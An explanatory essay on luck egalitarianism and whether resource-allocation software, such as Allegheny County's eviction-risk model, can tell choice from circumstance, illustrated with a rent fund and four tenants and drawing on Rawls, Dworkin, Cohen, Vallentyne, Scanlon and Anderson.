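# Separating choice from circumstance when AI systems allocate resources

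## The principle and the systems that would apply it

Responsibility-sensitive fairness is the principle that society should compensate people for disadvantages they did not choose but leave them to bear the results of choices they are responsible for. It is a principle of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have how much money, care, housing and other goods. Philosophers call the theories that defend it luck egalitarianism, a name that Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of these theories, coined in 1999. Many economists start from the same idea. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), for example, treats inequalities from effort or well-informed choice as possibly acceptable, and inequalities from parental income, race or sex as unfair.

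Public agencies and charities now use software to help decide which households get scarce support. Whether such software can apply the principle depends on what the principle means and what the software does.

### From Rawls to Cohen

The modern argument starts with the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) considered a society in which the law lets anyone compete for any position. Incomes there still depend on two things that nobody earns, the family and class people are born into (the social lottery) and the talents they are born with (the natural lottery). Better schooling for poor children would reduce the influence of family and class but not of inborn talent. Rawls saw no more reason to let inborn talent determine people's incomes than to let social class determine them. He added that even the willingness to make an effort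 depends on happy family and social circumstances.

Rawls's own rule, the difference principle, permits inequalities only where they improve the prospects of the worst-off group, whether or not its members' choices put them there. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave choice a larger role in his two-part 1981 article "What Is Equality?". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) sums up his aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up richer because they save or pick a more profitable line of work, but not because they were born with more marketable talent.

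Two papers from 1989 then put responsibility at the centre. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) proposed that, other things equal, it is bad if one person is worse off than another, unless her own voluntary choice or fault explains the gap. He pictured each person at the start of adulthood facing a decision tree that shows every option and its likely outcomes. Opportunity is equal when the best path through each tree has the same expected welfare, after an adjustment for people who are worse at choosing or at sticking to what they chose. He favoured equalising opportunity rather than welfare itself because he thought people should answer for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices.

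Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, stated the idea almost as a procedure that starts by asking whether a person with a disadvantage could have avoided it or could now overcome it. If she could have avoided it, she has no claim to compensation. If she could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, society should subsidise her effort to overcome it, unless that costs more than compensating her. Cohen warned that the answers would not always be this simple, but he held that these were always the right questions.

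### The terms

A circumstance is any factor for which a person is not responsible, such as parents, birthplace or disability. Cohen's example is a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair. Effort, a term from the economic models, covers everything for which a person counts as responsible, not only hard work. It would include the taste of Louis, a character Cohen borrows from Dworkin. Louis has taught himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs before he can be as content as other people. Neither philosopher would give him a larger allowance.

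Cohen did not think Louis deserved criticism. People may develop an expensive taste for all kinds of reasons, and he thought that was their own business as long as nobody else had to pay for it. In this literature, being responsible for something means bearing its cost, and doesn't necessarily mean being blamed for it.

Brute luck is the outcome of a risk that a person did not deliberately take, and option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble that the person could have foreseen and declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* illustrates the first with someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition and the second with someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins. If the person who goes blind could have bought suitable insurance and declined it, the blindness is still bad brute luck, but the poverty that follows reflects a gamble. If no such insurance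 existed, or only at an unreasonable price, the poverty is also at least partly brute luck. To tell which kind of luck someone had, one therefore has to know both what happened to her and what alternatives she had beforehand.

The cut is the line that a theory or system draws between circumstance and effort. Arneson uses the word in discussing Smith and Jones, who have the same money and similar tastes, but Smith must spend most of his share on expensive crutches. If only money counts as a resource, the two are equal. Arneson reports Dworkin's reply that this puts the cut in the wrong place, because Smith's legs belong among his resources and society owes him something for them. Luck egalitarians disagree about where the cut should fall, and critics object that the principle abandons people whose own bad choices have left them desperate.

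### A rent fund with four applicants

Suppose a rent fund holds $4,000. Four tenants apply, and each needs $2,000 to stay housed, so the fund can help two of them. Ana's employer laid her off. Ben quit his job to look for better work. Carla left work to care for her father. Dev's employer fired him for missing shifts because of his drinking.

On a first reading, the principle seems easy to apply to them. Ana took no gamble, so her loss looks like bad brute luck. Ben took a risk he could have declined, and it went badly. Dev could apparently have turned up sober. Carla made a choice, but her father's illness wasn't a gamble she took, so the second $2,000 appears to be hers.

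Each of these verdicts depends on facts that an application form may not contain. Ana may have turned down a safer job or declined insurance against losing her wages. Ben may have left a workplace that nobody should have to put up with. Carla foresaw the loss of income as clearly as Ben did, so a literal reading of Dworkin's definition would make her loss option luck as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with a rescuer who accepts the risk of burns to save someone from a burning house. On that definition, a rescuer who is burned has only suffered a bad gamble, but according to the encyclopedia, it is implausible that the resulting inequality is in no way unjust. Dev's drinking may be a choice, an illness or some of each.

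### How an allocation system works

A fund can avoid all of this by paying in order of application, and many do. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tenants facing eviction call a helpline, join a waiting list and show their documents to a social worker when their turn comes. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) worked with the county on a four-step process to replace the queue, described in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*.

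1. Record features. The researchers linked court records of evictions to county and state data on benefits, shelters, public housing, mental health care, emergency room visits and child welfare. This gave about 7,000 features for each tenant, such as the number of days since the last eviction.
2. Predict. A model learns which features, among past tenants, tended to precede the use of homelessness services within 12 months. It then produces a score for each tenant who now faces eviction.
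3. Rank. The system orders the tenants by score.
4. Divide the budget. The top 100 would get help, because the county can assist 100 people a month.

The predicted event is a recorded proxy for something nobody can observe directly. For example, people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas may never appear in the shelter records.

Other systems need far less data. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) examines prevention programmes in six jurisdictions of the San Francisco Bay Area, where applicants fill in an online risk screener. The programmes prioritise anyone who scores above a threshold or has experienced homelessness in the last two years. Of about 55,000 applications between May 2021 and July 2025, 61% qualified for priority. The last step can also include deciding how much to pay. The National Association of Counties (NACo) reported that Los Angeles County's pilot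 gave individuals either $4,000 or $6,000, chosen at random, to learn whether the extra $2,000 made enough difference to housing stability.

The Allegheny model was much better than the queue at identifying people at risk of homelessness. About 2% of tenants facing eviction used homelessness services within a year. The rate was 3% among those who had waited longest after an eviction order, 15% on a list that put the most recently homeless first, and 20% on lists from the best models. When the researchers ran a model alongside the existing process without acting on its output, 22 of the 100 people on its list used homelessness services within the year. Seventeen of them had neither asked for rental assistance nor received any.

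### Why a forecast is not a finding of responsibility

None of those four steps involves determining who was responsible for the missed rent. The data that Vajiac and colleagues list include how much the landlord claimed, who won in court and how often the tenant moved, but not why the tenant fell behind. Binns (2017) points out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that a deterministic model produces the same output for any two people with the same recorded attributes. If Ana and Dev had the same arrears and the same history with county services, they would get the same score.

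Adding a field for the reason would not solve the problem, because the model would use it only to help predict who will become homeless. Suppose that tenants who lose their jobs through drinking become homeless more often than tenants who are laid off. Dev's score would then rise above Ana's, and the fund would pay him first, even though the principle seemed to give Ana priority.

*Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) describes an assessment the county already uses to rank people for housing services by their predicted risk of psychiatric hospital stays, frequent emergency room visits, jail bookings and homelessness. In the figures for the tool's 2025 update, 39% of people with the top score had a jail booking, compared with 16% of everyone assessed. A high predicted risk of jail moves a person up the list, whereas an official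 judging fault might well move that person down.

The most predictive features also don't separate choice from circumstance. In one group that Vajiac and colleagues examined, the 100 highest-scoring tenants were 100 times as likely as the others to have had a mental health crisis in the previous three years. A past crisis helps the forecast equally whether it came from an illness that nobody chose or followed years of drug use that began with a choice.

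Forecasts of shelter use can also be checked in a way that judgments of responsibility can't. After 12 months, the county's records show who used a shelter, so the researchers can check the forecast, but nothing that happens in that time reveals whether Dev could have stopped drinking. To train a model on responsibility directly, someone would first have to judge past applicants, and the model would learn to reproduce those judgments, including any mistakes.

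A high risk of homelessness also doesn't mean that help will make a large difference. Klingmann and Gross cite evidence that many applicants who appear to be at high risk avoid homelessness without any support. Vajiac and colleagues therefore planned a randomised trial to find out whether rental assistance keeps the selected tenants housed. A risk score estimates only how likely a tenant is to lose her home. A fund manager may also want to know how much $2,000 would change that likelihood and how far the tenant caused the trouble herself.

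### Specification targets and four tests

To build the principle into software, someone has to turn it into a specification target, which is a stated rule or measure that a system must satisfy and that other people can test. Binns asks what "fair" could mean in terms developers can implement, and the Allegheny project gives one answer that anyone with the data could check. The researchers wanted the top 100 to include at least as large a share of the Black tenants who become homeless as of the white tenants who do. In their two best models, the ratio of the Black share to the white share was 1.34 and 1.14. The ratio for women relative to men was 0.90 and 0.87, a slight shortfall.

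Machine-learning researchers call this kind of target "equality of opportunity", a name that can confuse readers because the measure doesn't distinguish choice from circumstance. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) uses the same phrase for rules that divide resources without considering where people start, and reports that an overwhelming majority of research on fair allocation takes this approach. A fund could meet either standard without having a policy on the difference between Ana and Dev.

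A target that did express the principle would face four tests. One is whether anyone can define the line between choice and circumstance so precisely that two officials with the same facts would reach the same answer. Cohen conceded that a vast range of unclear cases lies between clear fault and clear bad luck. His example was grumpy people, who need more than others to be content, and it is hard to say whether they can help being grumpy.

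The fund would also need facts about each applicant to apply any agreed line between choice and circumstance. Arneson expected real agencies to be "staggeringly ignorant" of what they would need to know, partly because the facts are out of reach and partly because people do not trust governments to collect them. But he thought agencies could often judge roughly who faces very grim prospects. The Allegheny results suggest that individual measurement can be uneven even for an event that leaves a record. One of the best models identified 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who made up about half of the total.

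The measure also has to stay accurate once the fund rewards it. If the fund announces that it pays tenants who lost their jobs in layoffs and refuses those who quit, Ben has a reason to ask his old employer to write "laid off" on the form. The employer may see no harm in agreeing. That field on the form would then be less accurate than it was before rent depended on it.

The last test is how much harm errors do. The fund can pay someone who, on the principle, should have borne the loss, leaving $2,000 less for someone else. Or it can refuse someone who did not cause her own trouble, who may then lose her home and will also have an official finding against her. Mistaken risk forecasts do relatively little harm of this second kind. Of the 100 tenants whom the Allegheny model picked out for May 2019, 25 became homeless within a year and 32 within four years, but the rest were also facing eviction,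 so help with their rent would hardly have been wasted. A mistaken finding of fault takes that help away. How many mistakes of one kind to accept to prevent one of the other is a moral question, and whoever sets the threshold for payment decides it, even if they don't realize it.

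## Whether choice can be told apart from luck

Suppose the rent fund learns more about Ben and Dev than their forms show. Ben left a secure warehouse job because he found the work deadening, and he knew he might not get another in time to pay his rent. Dev grew up with parents who drank, began drinking at fourteen and has wanted to stop for years. Philosophers who accept responsibility-sensitive fairness could still disagree about what the fund owes each of them, because they have different views of what counts as luck and what counts as choice.

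### Dworkin's cut and Cohen's

Dworkin assigns tastes and ambitions to the person, and money and physical and mental abilities to the person's circumstances. In his view, only shortfalls in circumstances call for compensation. Dworkin denied that this made him a luck egalitarian, though Markovits (2008), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity*, sees a strong case for reading him as one.

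Cohen thought Dworkin drew this line in the wrong place. He imagined two men, Fred and Paul, with the same resources. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and hates fishing, which he can. Because Paul has the same resources as Fred, he gets nothing under Dworkin's theory. Cohen would subsidise the photography, because Paul can't help what he enjoys. He would also buy expensive medicine for a man who moves his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen argued that Dworkin could not justify helping this man, because his abilities are unimpaired.

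People acquire many tastes without choosing them, and they develop some abilities through practice. Cohen suspected that Dworkin's distinction seems plausible only because people assume that we choose our tastes but not our abilities. In both cases, he would ask whether the person is responsible for the shortfall. Someone who recklessly neglected her abilities would have no more claim to compensation than Louis has for his claret.

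Dworkin would count Ben's wish for more interesting work as an ambition, so Ben would bear the cost of pursuing it. Cohen noted that people choose which career to pursue but don't always choose which one they prefer, and he thought this might limit their responsibility for pursuing an expensive one. If Ben can't help finding warehouse work deadening, he may have a partial claim to help with that cost.

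Dev's case depends on an exception Dworkin made for cravings, which are tastes a person wishes he did not have because they interfere with the life he wants. Dworkin treated cravings as handicaps, so Dev has a claim to help, but an equally dependent drinker who had never asked himself whether he wanted to drink would not. Cohen thought it unfair to refuse people help because they are unreflective. He would ask whether Dev could have avoided the dependence or could overcome it now. If a free treatment would work and Dev accepted it, Cohen would provide it whether Dev gave up drink gladly or with regret.

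Cohen later amended his rule in response to an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A man brought up in a strict religion suffers from guilt. He didn't choose the religion, so Cohen's rule seemed to require compensating him, which is odd because he believes he ought to feel guilty. The amended rule compensates people only for disadvantages that they did not choose and would choose not to suffer. The believer has no claim under this rule because he would choose to keep his guilt. A lover of obscure, expensive music still has a claim because he would happily do without the expense, though he would keep the taste. Cohen expected the amendment to make almost no difference to policy, but the fund would also have to determine what an applicant would choose if he could, which no record shows.

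### Control and choice

Cohen's question about whether someone could have avoided a disadvantage can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a control account, on which people are responsible only for what they control, from a choice account, on which they are responsible only for what results in the right way from their choices.

The two accounts usually agree, but they can give different answers if the cases change slightly. Suppose Ben's employer had already decided to dismiss him on the day he resigned. Ben chose to leave, but he had no control over losing his job because he would have lost it anyway. Now suppose Dev kept putting off deciding whether to ask for sick leave until it was too late. He could have saved his job, but he never chose to lose it. A fund that judged the men by what they chose would hold Ben responsible and excuse Dev, while one that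 judged them by what they controlled would do the opposite.

The fund also has to specify what it is asking whether a person is responsible for. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who deliberately develops a taste for leisure driving when petrol is cheap and looks likely to stay cheap. The price then soars. She is responsible for liking to drive, but not for being poor as a result. If a recession began a month after Ben resigned, he may likewise be responsible for leaving his job but not for still being out of work.

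### The regress argument

A more general argument threatens both accounts. Applied to Dev, it goes like this:

1. If the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, so is the thing itself.
2. Dev is therefore responsible for missing his shifts only if he is responsible for what caused him to miss them, such as drinking the night before.
3. He is responsible for that drinking only if he is responsible for its causes, including the dependence he developed as a teenager.
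4. The causes of the dependence have causes too, and the chain soon reaches his parents' drinking and events before his birth, which he neither chose nor controlled.
5. Missing his shifts was therefore bad luck.

The same steps apply to Ben's resignation and to everything else anyone does. Most philosophers think that if nobody is responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism requires equality of outcome. The fund would then have no reason to treat Ben and Dev differently from Ana, whose employer laid her off.

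Randomness in the causes of a person's actions may not help separate choice from luck. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) argues that the threat to the moral significance of choice remains even if a person's physical constitution and outside influences make his actions only probable.

Many philosophers consider the conclusion absurd and reject the first step. But the step has some appeal, because many people would excuse an adult offender whose crimes result from a deprived childhood, and the obvious explanation is that he had no control over what made him an offender. Anyone who rejects the step needs another explanation of why a deprived childhood excuses him when other backgrounds do not.

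John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look for the difference between choice and luck in the process that produced the action. They are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier events determined it. On their account, a person is responsible if he acted from a process that is sufficiently sensitive to reasons, such as ordinary deliberation, and has at some point taken responsibility for acting in that way. Ben seems to qualify, since he weighed the risk and might well have stayed for better pay. For Dev, the fund would need to know whether a good enough reason, such as a final warning, would have got him to work sober.

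To apply this account, a system would have to observe how a person behaves when his reasons change. Records show only how he responded to the reasons he actually had. They may include some evidence, such as Dev staying sober throughout a trial period at an earlier job, but someone would still have to decide how much sensitivity to reasons is enough.

Susan Hurley also rejected the first step. According to Metapsychology's review of her 2003 book, *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, she argued that responsibility cannot require control over the causes of our actions, because those causes always go back to before we were born. She too made responsibility depend on responding to reasons, but she added the condition that people's upbringing must have equipped them to respond reasonably well to the reasons that really exist. If Dev's childhood taught him that drink is a sensible answer to every bad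 day, he may fail this condition. A system would need to know his history and have a standard for what counts as a good reason, which is a value judgment that data cannot supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether either reply can explain why a deprived childhood excuses people.

Hurley raised a separate objection to the aim of removing luck. Two people might be stranded on different islands, one fertile and one barren, until a passing ship unloads fertiliser on the barren island and makes them equally well off. Neither had any control over this, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was. Hurley concluded that the aim of removing luck can neither justify equality nor determine what equality requires. Luck egalitarians can reply that they start from equality and use luck only to decide which departures from it are acceptable. The designer of an allocation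 system would also have to choose a starting point, such as equal shares, because an instruction to remove the influence of luck does not specify a distribution on its own.

Cohen accepted that his theory might leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem". He thought it helped that choice is a matter of degree, though he did not say how to measure the degree. For example, the more relevant information Ben had when he resigned, the less he can complain about the result.

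### Responsibility as a change in probability

In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne (2010) proposes measuring a person's contribution to an outcome by how much her choice changes its probability from what it was just before she chose. He attributes the rest to luck. In his example, a woman can lend money and have $2 tomorrow, or keep it and have $1. Her character and situation make her 90% likely to lend. If she lends, her choice raises the probability of ending up with $2 from 90% to 100%, so she is responsible for only 10 percentage points of it. If she keeps the money, her choice lowers that probability from 90% to 0%, and she is responsible for the 90-point drop.

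Suppose Dev was 90% likely to miss his shift, and Ben, who had never left a job, was 10% likely to resign. Dev would be responsible for 10 points and Ben for 90.

The measure also applies to gambles. Two people are each 90% likely to buy a $1 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $200. Both buy one, and one of them wins. Most luck egalitarians believe this is pure option luck and the winner owes nothing. Vallentyne instead attributes 90% of the luck in the draw to brute luck, because each person was already 90% likely to play, and he calculates that the winner should transfer $90 to the loser.

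Vallentyne defends this with an example of two walkers who take a short path where thugs sometimes attack people. If a landslide had blocked the only other path, everyone would agree that an attack was brute luck. He finds it implausible that the attack would become entirely option luck if the other path were open but the walkers were 99% likely to take the short one anyway.

One awkward consequence is that predictable people get little credit or blame for anything. A tenant who was almost certain to pay her rent gets almost no credit for paying it. Vallentyne answers that small contributions add up. If someone is 90% likely to press the right button each time and has to press it 32 times in a row to win $1,000, she starts with about a 3% chance of winning. If she wins, her choices together account for nearly all of the $1,000.

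Compatibilists will object that if earlier events fully determined Dev's choice, its probability was already 100%, so the measure gives him no responsibility for it. Vallentyne accepts this result because he thinks people can be responsible only for choices that earlier events left open. He also thinks such choices need not be arbitrary, since people can still make them for reasons.

A predictive model does not supply the numbers Vallentyne needs, because it estimates a probability from recorded data, whereas Vallentyne means the true probability for one person at one moment, given everything about the world. Suppose a model puts Dev's chance of missing a shift at 40% based on his work history, and at 90% after the county adds his medical records. His measured responsibility falls from 60 points to 10, although nothing about Dev has changed. If a model predicted everyone perfectly, nobody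 would count as responsible, which is also the conclusion of the regress argument.

### Effort that depends on talent

Many luck egalitarians treat talent as luck and effort as choice. Rawls doubted that anyone could separate the two, because talented people are more likely to try hard. Cohen read this as the practical point that some effort deserves reward, but nobody can tell how much of it does. He replied that this was no reason to ignore effort, since a tax system could reward it at some rate between 0% and 100%.

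The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which more information doesn't solve the problem. Four people share 80 units of reward.

| Person | Talent | Effort | Effort if talent were reversed | Actual reward | Reward for actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | High | 10 | 17.5 |
| Beatrice | High | High | Low | 30 | 22.5 |
| Claude | Low | High | High | 20 | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | High | Low | Low | 20 | 17.5 |

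If effort has nothing to do with talent, the last column is a reasonable answer. Claude and Beatrice tried equally hard, so they receive the same amount. The same is true of Adam and Dorothy. But the fourth column shows that Adam would have tried hard if he had been talented, and that Beatrice would not have tried hard if she had lacked talent. Adam can say that he and Beatrice differ only in luck, so it is unfair that she receives more.

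One could instead reward each person's average effort across both situations. Claude would then receive the most, Dorothy the least, and Adam and Beatrice equal amounts in between. But Beatrice can complain that she worked as hard as Claude and received less only because she would have worked less hard in a situation she never faced.

Dev could make the same complaint about his upbringing as Adam. If he would have been a reliable worker with sober parents, his missed shifts are due more to his childhood than to him. Ben might never have dared to resign if he had grown up in a family that had lost its home. The fund would need to know how each man would have behaved with a different childhood to reward average effort, and nobody can observe that. The economist John Roemer avoids the question by comparing each person's effort only with that of people in the same circumstances.

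### A farmer with two bad options

Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck also needs adjusting when every option is risky. The encyclopedia describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing his crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. He chooses the first, and cold destroys the crop. By Dworkin's definition this is option luck, because he could have declined that risk, even though he would probably have lost the crop anyway. The encyclopedia treats his loss as mostly brute luck and partly option luck, in proportions that depend on how much he could have improved his prospects by choosing differently.

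A simple measure of this is the share of the risk the farmer could have avoided. The other option would have removed 5 of the 75 percentage points, or about 7%. Vallentyne's measure gives a different answer because it also depends on what he was likely to do. If he was 90% likely to accept the risk of cold, his choice raised the chance of losing the crop by only half a point, from 74.5% to 75%. If he was 90% likely to accept the risk of flooding, it raised the chance by 4.5 points.

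For Ben, the avoidable share depends on how safe his old job was. Suppose quitting gave him a 50% chance of falling behind on his rent, and staying would have given him a 5% chance. He could then have avoided 90% of the risk from quitting by staying. If the warehouse was about to close and staying carried a 45% risk, he could have avoided only 10% of the risk from quitting. An agency might estimate these figures from layoff rates and job-search records, but they would describe workers like Ben rather than Ben himself.

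The same calculation counts against Dev. If missing shifts gave him an 80% chance of losing his job and turning up sober would have cut it to 5%, he could have avoided about 94% of the risk. But this assumes that turning up sober was an option for him in the way that staying put was for Ben, and the fund was trying to find out whether it was.

### Scanlon and the quality of the options

Scanlon suggests looking at the options people had. He imagines town officials who must move hazardous waste. They put up fences and signs and warn everyone to stay away. One man never hears the warnings, goes for his usual walk and damages his lungs. A woman hears them, climbs the fence out of curiosity and suffers the same injury. One appealing view, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, is that she gave up her right to complain by choosing to go in.

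Scanlon thinks the woman can't complain because the town gave her a good opportunity to avoid the danger, with clear information and other protections, not because she chose to take the risk. He supports this with the example of a man who hears the warning, forgets it and exercises in his yard as the trucks pass. The man never decided to take a risk, yet he has no more grounds for complaint than the woman if the town did enough to warn him. Scanlon adds that a voluntary choice doesn't settle whether someone can complain if the conditions for choosing were bad. People know that they sometimes choose badly, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes.

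On this view, the fund would ask what options each man had. Ben had a secure job and could have looked for another while he kept it, so he seems to have had a fair chance to avoid trouble. For Dev, the fund would ask whether he could get treatment or take sick leave, and whether his employer warned him. His case is strong if the nearest clinic had a nine-month waiting list, and much weaker if he could have started treatment the same week.

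A system could check most of these facts without judging anyone's willpower, because Scanlon usually values options by what they are worth to people in general. The weakness of this approach is that an offer of treatment most people could use may be worth little to someone who has drunk heavily since he was fourteen. Scanlon also leaves open how much is enough, and he says political philosophers disagree about this. The libertarian Robert Nozick thought society had done enough if nobody had violated the person's rights, while Rawls set a much higher standard.

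### What a system could calculate

Vallentyne's change in probability and the farmer's avoidable risk are both definable quantities. An agency could roughly estimate avoidable risk from group data, but nobody can observe the individual probabilities that Vallentyne's measure requires. Scanlon's view gives a checklist that two officials could apply in the same way once someone had decided which options are good enough.

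The other accounts don't give a system a quantity to calculate. A careful interviewer might form a sensible opinion about whether Dev disowns his craving, could have avoided it or would have responded to a better reason. But two interviewers could hear the same story and disagree, and none of these accounts includes a threshold that would show which was right. The regress argument gives a definite answer, but it is the same for every applicant.

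How much this matters depends on how closely the fund means to follow the principle. Markovits distinguishes theories that require each person's share to track responsibility exactly from more modest ones that only adjust shares in light of it. An exact version needs a complete measure of every applicant's responsibility, while a modest one could work with a few broad categories.

Even broad categories depend on which measure the fund adopts. With the figures used here, Ben is far more responsible than Dev on Vallentyne's measure, so Dev would get the $2,000. If the fund measures avoidable risk instead, the two men are about equally responsible, and it would have to choose between them on other grounds.

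## The harshness objection and the replies to it

Whichever measure of responsibility the fund adopts, someone will score badly on it and may lose his home. Suppose Dev really could have turned up sober every day. Many philosophers think it would still be wrong to let him end up on the street, and their harshness objection is that a principle permitting this must be mistaken. Luck egalitarians have several replies, which would lead the fund to spend its $4,000 in different ways.

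### Anderson's argument

Almost all egalitarians accept that a state must treat every citizen with equal respect and concern. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that luck egalitarians fail to meet this standard, both when they refuse people help and when they provide it.

Anderson's main example is an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Witnesses tell the police who was at fault, the police tell the ambulance crew, and the crew leave him to die by the road. In practice, a crew would have good reason to rescue everyone first and let others settle fault, so Anderson extends the example to a point where the driver is on a respirator and a judicial hearing has found him at fault. On the strict version of luck egalitarianism that she takes from the philosopher Eric Rakowski, he has no claim to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight,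 the same view allows a post office to admit the guide dogs of people born blind but refuse his.

Rakowski's version is also hard on people who have done nothing reckless. Firefighters chose a dangerous job, and some Californians chose to live near a fault line, so neither group could claim public help if they were harmed by the danger they knew about. A mother who drops her insurance to pay for food would also count as having declined cover. Anderson focuses particularly on people, almost all of them women, who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives. On Rakowski's view, they have chosen a way of life that nobody else has to pay for.

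Carla is in this position, so a fund that followed Rakowski would pay Ana and refuse the other three. The fund would have $2,000 left, and no applicant would have a claim to it.

Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) objects that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises proposed leaving anyone to die. Arneson supported compulsory pension contributions, and even Rakowski allowed that there may be paternalistic reasons to make people insure themselves. Anderson had considered this defence and found it insulting, because it amounts to telling citizens that they are too stupid to run their own lives.

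Knight concedes more to Anderson about carers. He thinks luck egalitarians had relied too heavily on market wages, but that under their principle a state can top up the income of people whose choices benefit everyone. Without Carla, someone else would have to pay for her father's care. Anderson would also support Carla, but because she sees the whole economy as a joint effort in which some people can earn wages only because others look after their dependants. The fund could pay Carla on either view, but under Knight's approach its staff would need a list of socially valuable choices.

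### What claimants have to reveal

Anderson has a separate complaint about how luck egalitarians treat the people they do help. She imagines a State Equality Board that encloses a letter with each compensation cheque. The Board tells people with few marketable talents that others don't value what they can produce, so those with superior abilities will share some of what they earn. She doubts that any self-respecting citizen could read this without feeling insulted. She thinks leaving out the letter wouldn't help, because the reason for the payment would be the same.

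Knight replies that bad luck gives no one reason to feel superior, since the same thing could have happened to the people who pay. He also reports that Anderson later narrowed her charge to two kinds of compensation. The first is for personal qualities that others find repugnant or pathetic, which has little to do with rent. The second is any payment that depends on claimants proving they were not responsible for their trouble. A fund that applied responsibility-sensitive fairness to individual tenants would make payments of the second kind.

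Wolff had already argued in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) that requiring such proof would shame people even in an ideal egalitarian society, because those who want compensation for a lack of talent have to reveal it to the state. Suppose Ana has been out of work for eight months while her former colleagues have all found jobs. To show that her unemployment is bad luck, she has to document every rejection and persuade an official that nobody wants to hire her.

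Firth (2013) replies in *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* that in an ideal egalitarian society nobody would judge a person's worth by her marketable talents, so Ana would have nothing to be ashamed of. That may be right about such a society, but a rent fund has to work in one where many people do judge each other this way.

Knight compares the questioning to an insurance policy that requires claimants to tell the truth. But an insurer who asks how a fire started needs to know much less about the customer than an official who asks why Dev drinks. Anderson's own example is a smoker with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. Officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted pressure from his comrades, how much smoking relieved the stress of combat, and what chances he had to quit after the war. She adds that such inquiries reward people for denying responsibility.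 Dev would have a better chance of getting his rent paid if he said he was helpless than if he said he could stop drinking and intended to.

### Equality as a relation between citizens

Anderson's alternative is democratic equality, which treats equality as a relation between people in which nobody dominates, exploits or looks down on anyone else. On this view, the distribution of goods matters because it affects that relation. She uses the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, the things a person is really able to do or be. She argues that a state should guarantee the capabilities people need to function as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens of a democracy. Anderson calls homelessness "a condition of profound unfreedom" and counts access to a home among these capabilities, along with access to food, medical care and education.

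The guarantee lasts for life, and people don't lose it by choosing badly. Anderson limits its cost by restricting which goods the state provides, without asking what caused each loss. A smoker gets treatment for lung cancer however responsible she was for smoking, but no compensation for the fear or the lost enjoyment of life. The state can also tax cigarettes to cover the cost of treating smokers, so they pay before they fall ill and nobody questions them afterwards. And it can make an income conditional on work for people who are able to work, can find a job and have no conflicting duties.

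Under democratic equality, all four tenants in the rent fund example have a claim to stay housed. The fund could expect Ben to accept a suitable job, but it couldn't let him be evicted for having left his last one. It would need to know which tenants were about to lose their homes, but it wouldn't need to know why. Meeting all four claims would cost $8,000. With only $4,000, the fund would have to choose two tenants by some other method, such as the size of the harm they face or a lottery.

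Knight mainly objects that the guarantee is too low. He calculates that it might secure little more than basic necessities and a wage at or below the legal minimum, and it would let rich families pass on their fortunes untouched. Anderson does say that large income differences are less troubling once everyone has enough, provided that money can't easily buy status or political influence. This dispute matters less for a rent fund than for a tax system, because everyone who applies to the fund is near the bottom of the income distribution.

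### Four versions of the objection

Critics who call luck egalitarianism harsh may have quite different faults in mind. Albertsen and Nielsen (2020) distinguish four such faults in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?*

The simplest form of the objection is that luck egalitarianism gives counterintuitive results. The philosopher Norman Daniels thought that most people would want to fix a skier's broken leg whoever was to blame. Luck egalitarians reply that intuitions change when there isn't enough for everyone. If an ambulance crew can save either a reckless driver or the pedestrian he hit, ignoring fault seems less obviously right. The rent fund never has enough for everyone, so paying Dev means refusing someone else.

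Another version of the objection concerns how badly off people end up, whatever they did. Luck egalitarians can agree that leaving Dev on the street would be terrible, but say that a value other than justice, such as charity, requires helping him.

A third version of the objection is about proportion. The economist Marc Fleurbaey described Bert, who rides his motorcycle without a helmet because he enjoys the wind in his hair. Bert crashes and will die without an operation he can't afford. He made a mistake, but death is far too severe a consequence for it. This objection assumes that people should bear some of the consequences of their choices, so it conflicts with Daniels's view that fault shouldn't affect treatment. It also gives no reason to help Bullet Bob, a character Albertsen and Nielsen invented, who plays Russian roulette for a living and suffers exactly the kind of injury he risked.

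The version that Albertsen and Nielsen think survives is a charge of inconsistency, which they find in Anderson's article:

1. Egalitarians believe that every person's life matters equally.
2. A state must therefore treat every citizen with equal respect and concern.
3. A state that abandons people in terrible circumstances, even through their own fault, does not treat them this way.
4. Luck egalitarianism permits states to abandon such people, or to help them only in disrespectful ways.
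5. Luck egalitarianism therefore conflicts with the belief in equality on which it rests.

An appeal to charity doesn't answer this argument, because it concedes that luck egalitarian justice alone fails to treat people as equals. Albertsen and Nielsen conclude that luck egalitarians must reject the third step and explain how a state can respect Dev while leaving him on the street. They suspect that many luck egalitarians believe this is possible, but find few arguments for it. They call the challenge "strong but not necessarily decisive".

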